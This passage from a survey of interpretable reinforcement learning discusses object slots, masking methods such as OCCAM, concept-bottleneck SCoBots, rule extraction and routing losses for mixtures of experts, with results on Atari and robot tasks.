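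To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues looked at 39 contacts between the arm and an object. The entries in the object's vector began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but not yet touching. The vector for the cube therefore also contained some information about the arm. They suspect that this, together with occasional swaps of objects between vectors, disrupted the policy. They did not test this explanation by correcting the vectors, and they trained each agent only twice.

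One can test a slot for this fault in a simulator by keeping the cube still and moving only the arm. The cube's slot should hardly change, except when the arm hides the cube. To detect swaps, one can match slots to objects at the start of an episode and check whether the same pairing still fits best at the end. Probing each slot for every other object would show whether the slots divide the scene, which Racah and Chandar's slots did not do.

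These checks are easier to rely on if the encoder does not change later. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026), the slot encoder stays frozen while robot policies learn several tasks. If policy training also changes the encoder, researchers have to repeat the checks afterwards.

### Showing the encoder only objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, keep an ordinary encoder and restrict what it sees. Their method, OCCAM, finds a bounding box for each object and blacks out everything else. It has four versions:

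- *Object masks* keep the original picture inside the boxes.
- *Binary masks* fill every box with white.
- *Class masks* give each kind of object its own shade.
- *Planes* put each kind of object in a separate black-and-white picture.

Planes come closest to a separate encoder for each object, because the first layer has separate weights for each plane. But that layer then adds up its responses to all the planes, and nothing keeps the objects separate afterwards.

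The researchers trained agents on 12 Atari games, with three runs each, and tested them in modified versions of the games without retraining. The boxes came from OCAtari, so the results assume a nearly perfect detector. The table gives average game scores.

| Game | Ordinary pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, original | 96.3 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Boxing, fighters in new colours | −2.4 | 76.8 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
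| Pong, original | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, opponent stops after each shot | −4.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Riverraid, original | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,932 |

Masking made the agents much less sensitive to colour, but it can also remove information they need. In Riverraid, the masks remove the river because it is not an object, even though the player's jet has to stay within its banks. This made no difference to the score in the original game, apparently because the agents had learned the river's usual course. When the researchers replaced the river with a straight one of constant width, the masked agents lost 63–67% of their score and the pixel agent lost 15%.

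A good score in the original game therefore doesn't show that the masks kept everything the agent needs. One should also change the non-object features that matter in the game, such as walls and riverbanks, one at a time. The pixel agent needs the same test, because the masks don't cause every drop in score. In a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, the score with planes fell from 7,188 to 264, but the score with pixels also fell, from 3,174 to 168.

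Masks don't determine how the agent uses the remaining objects either. In *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues swapped the two fighters' positions in Boxing. The average score with object masks fell from 93 to −6, although the results varied widely.

### Passing on only named concepts

With masks, the encoder can still compute anything it likes from the objects. A concept bottleneck limits the policy to quantities that a person has named. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind, called SCoBots, which work in three stages:

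1. An object extractor turns each frame into a list of objects with their type, position, size, colour and orientation.
2. Fixed functions compute relations from the list, such as the speed of an object or the distance between two objects.
3. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm then converts it into a decision tree.

The decision tree gives a reason for each action. For example, in one frame of a skiing game, the agent steers right because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

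On nine Atari games, SCoBots did at least about as well as agents that saw the pixels, and slightly better on five. The comparison somewhat favours SCoBots, because people had removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. In the skiing game, the pixel agent and SCoBots without this help both did worse than random play, while SCoBots with it reached human-level scores.

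The most useful result came from Pong, where the tree showed that the agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their heights is above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both the SCoBot and the pixel agent fell to the level of random play. The pixel agent had seemed to play sensibly because its attribution maps highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. After the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained it, the SCoBot could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

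This is a strong argument for bottlenecks, but it also shows that a correct name can mislead. The number called "opponent's height" did measure the opponent's height, but the agent used it as a stand-in for the ball's height. Deleting the ball from the list of concepts would not have stopped the agent from following the ball. Before concluding that a deleted object has no influence, one should check whether a probe can predict it from the remaining concepts.

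Blüml and colleagues argue that the Pong problem can be solved without named concepts, because their masked agents did much better when the opponent stopped moving. But those agents could still see the opponent, and the 95% interval for the score with planes ran from −1 to 20. Masks made reliance on the opponent less likely, while deleting the opponent from the bottleneck ruled out direct use of its position.

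Any information the vocabulary leaves out is lost. Delfosse and colleagues note that their concepts don't include the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. An agent may also compute quantities that nobody has named. Without the relations, the decision trees did worse on six of the nine games, but the neural networks did significantly worse on only one, because a network can work out distances from positions. If the final stage is a network, naming its inputs therefore doesn't identify everything it computes from them.

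SCoBots also took their objects from OCAtari. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with a detector that learned from unlabelled images, and replaced the decision tree with a set of if-then rules. The best rule-based agent with this detector scored 14.4 in Pong, against 15.0 with the true objects, and 51.8 in Boxing, against 91.2. In the skiing game, which they used only to test the detector, it labelled many trees as the player. A rule about "the player" would often be about a tree, so the detector's errors need to be measured for each object before the rules can be trusted.

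Rules can also play differently from the network they come from. In Pong, with the true objects and all relations as input, the network scored 17.4 and its rules 4.8. Someone who reads those rules learns only how the rules play. The best options are to use the rules as the agent or to measure how often the rules and the network choose the same action.

### Rewarding the right routing

In a mixture, a designer can impose specialisation by adding a training loss that penalises routing a task to the wrong expert. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* uses the loss

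$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \log p_{x, e_x},$$

where $x$ runs over $N$ word fragments, $e_x$ is the expert assigned to the task that $x$ belongs to, and $p_{x, e_x}$ is the probability that the router gives this expert. A fragment adds 0.69 to the sum if the assigned expert has a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it has 0.9.

This loss produced the clear match between tasks and experts described earlier. The models had a single layer and completed factual sentences, such as ones stating which country a place is in. With 20 tasks and seven experts, accuracy was 91.2% with the loss, 89.6% without it and 87.6% with only one expert. Across all the settings with several experts, the loss changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +3.8 percentage points, so imposing the division barely reduced accuracy even in the worst case.

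The loss needs a task label for every training example, and because there were more tasks than experts, someone had to decide which tasks would share an expert. The paper proves that a transformer with an expert for each task can store this kind of knowledge, and that each expert's size need depend only on its own task, but the proof shows only that such a network exists. The experiments measure routing and accuracy. They do not test what each expert contains or what happens when one is removed.

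One could add the same loss to an agent like CARE by replacing the router's probabilities with routing weights. If the weights depend only on the task, it is simpler to set them by hand, as in one version of CARE's mapping. The loss is more useful when the routing also depends on the observation. In either case, it directly enforces specialisation only in the routing, so the encoder assigned to drawers could still output nothing but the gripper's position.

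*MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a "specialization loss" to train an encoder that infers a drone's mass or loss of thrust from its recent flight. It uses one such encoder for all conditions, so despite its name, the loss can't divide work among several.

### Imposed and discovered specialisation

A division imposed by design can help show that some information did not influence an action, which is hard to establish by searching a trained network. A SCoBot that doesn't receive the opponent's position can respond to the opponent only through other concepts correlated with that position. In the CoinRun agent, by contrast, removing the saw pattern left more than half of the ability to avoid saws intact, and nothing in the agent's design narrowed down where the remaining ability came from.

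Imposing the division also simplifies the statistics. The designer names the drawer encoder before the test, so researchers don't have to match encoders across training runs or correct for picking the best of six.

A specialist discovered after training is better evidence about what training does than one the designer built in. If eight out of ten CARE agents developed an encoder for both drawer tasks, and a shuffled control did not, this would suggest that drawers are a useful unit for such agents. A high routing weight for encoder 2 on the drawer tasks shows only that the assignment worked if the designer had assigned encoder 2 to those tasks.

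Some of the tests described earlier are therefore uninformative when an encoder's specialisation is imposed. Suppose encoder 2 has a weight of 1 on the drawer tasks and 0 on all others. Removing it can't affect the other tasks but will probably ruin the drawer tasks, because the policy has no other source of information about the current state. The encoder would get a high selectivity score even if it represented only the gripper.

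A test is informative only if an agent built this way could still fail it. For example, one could move the cabinet to a place it never occupied in training, check whether a probe can still decode the handle's position from encoder 2, and repeat the swap test there.
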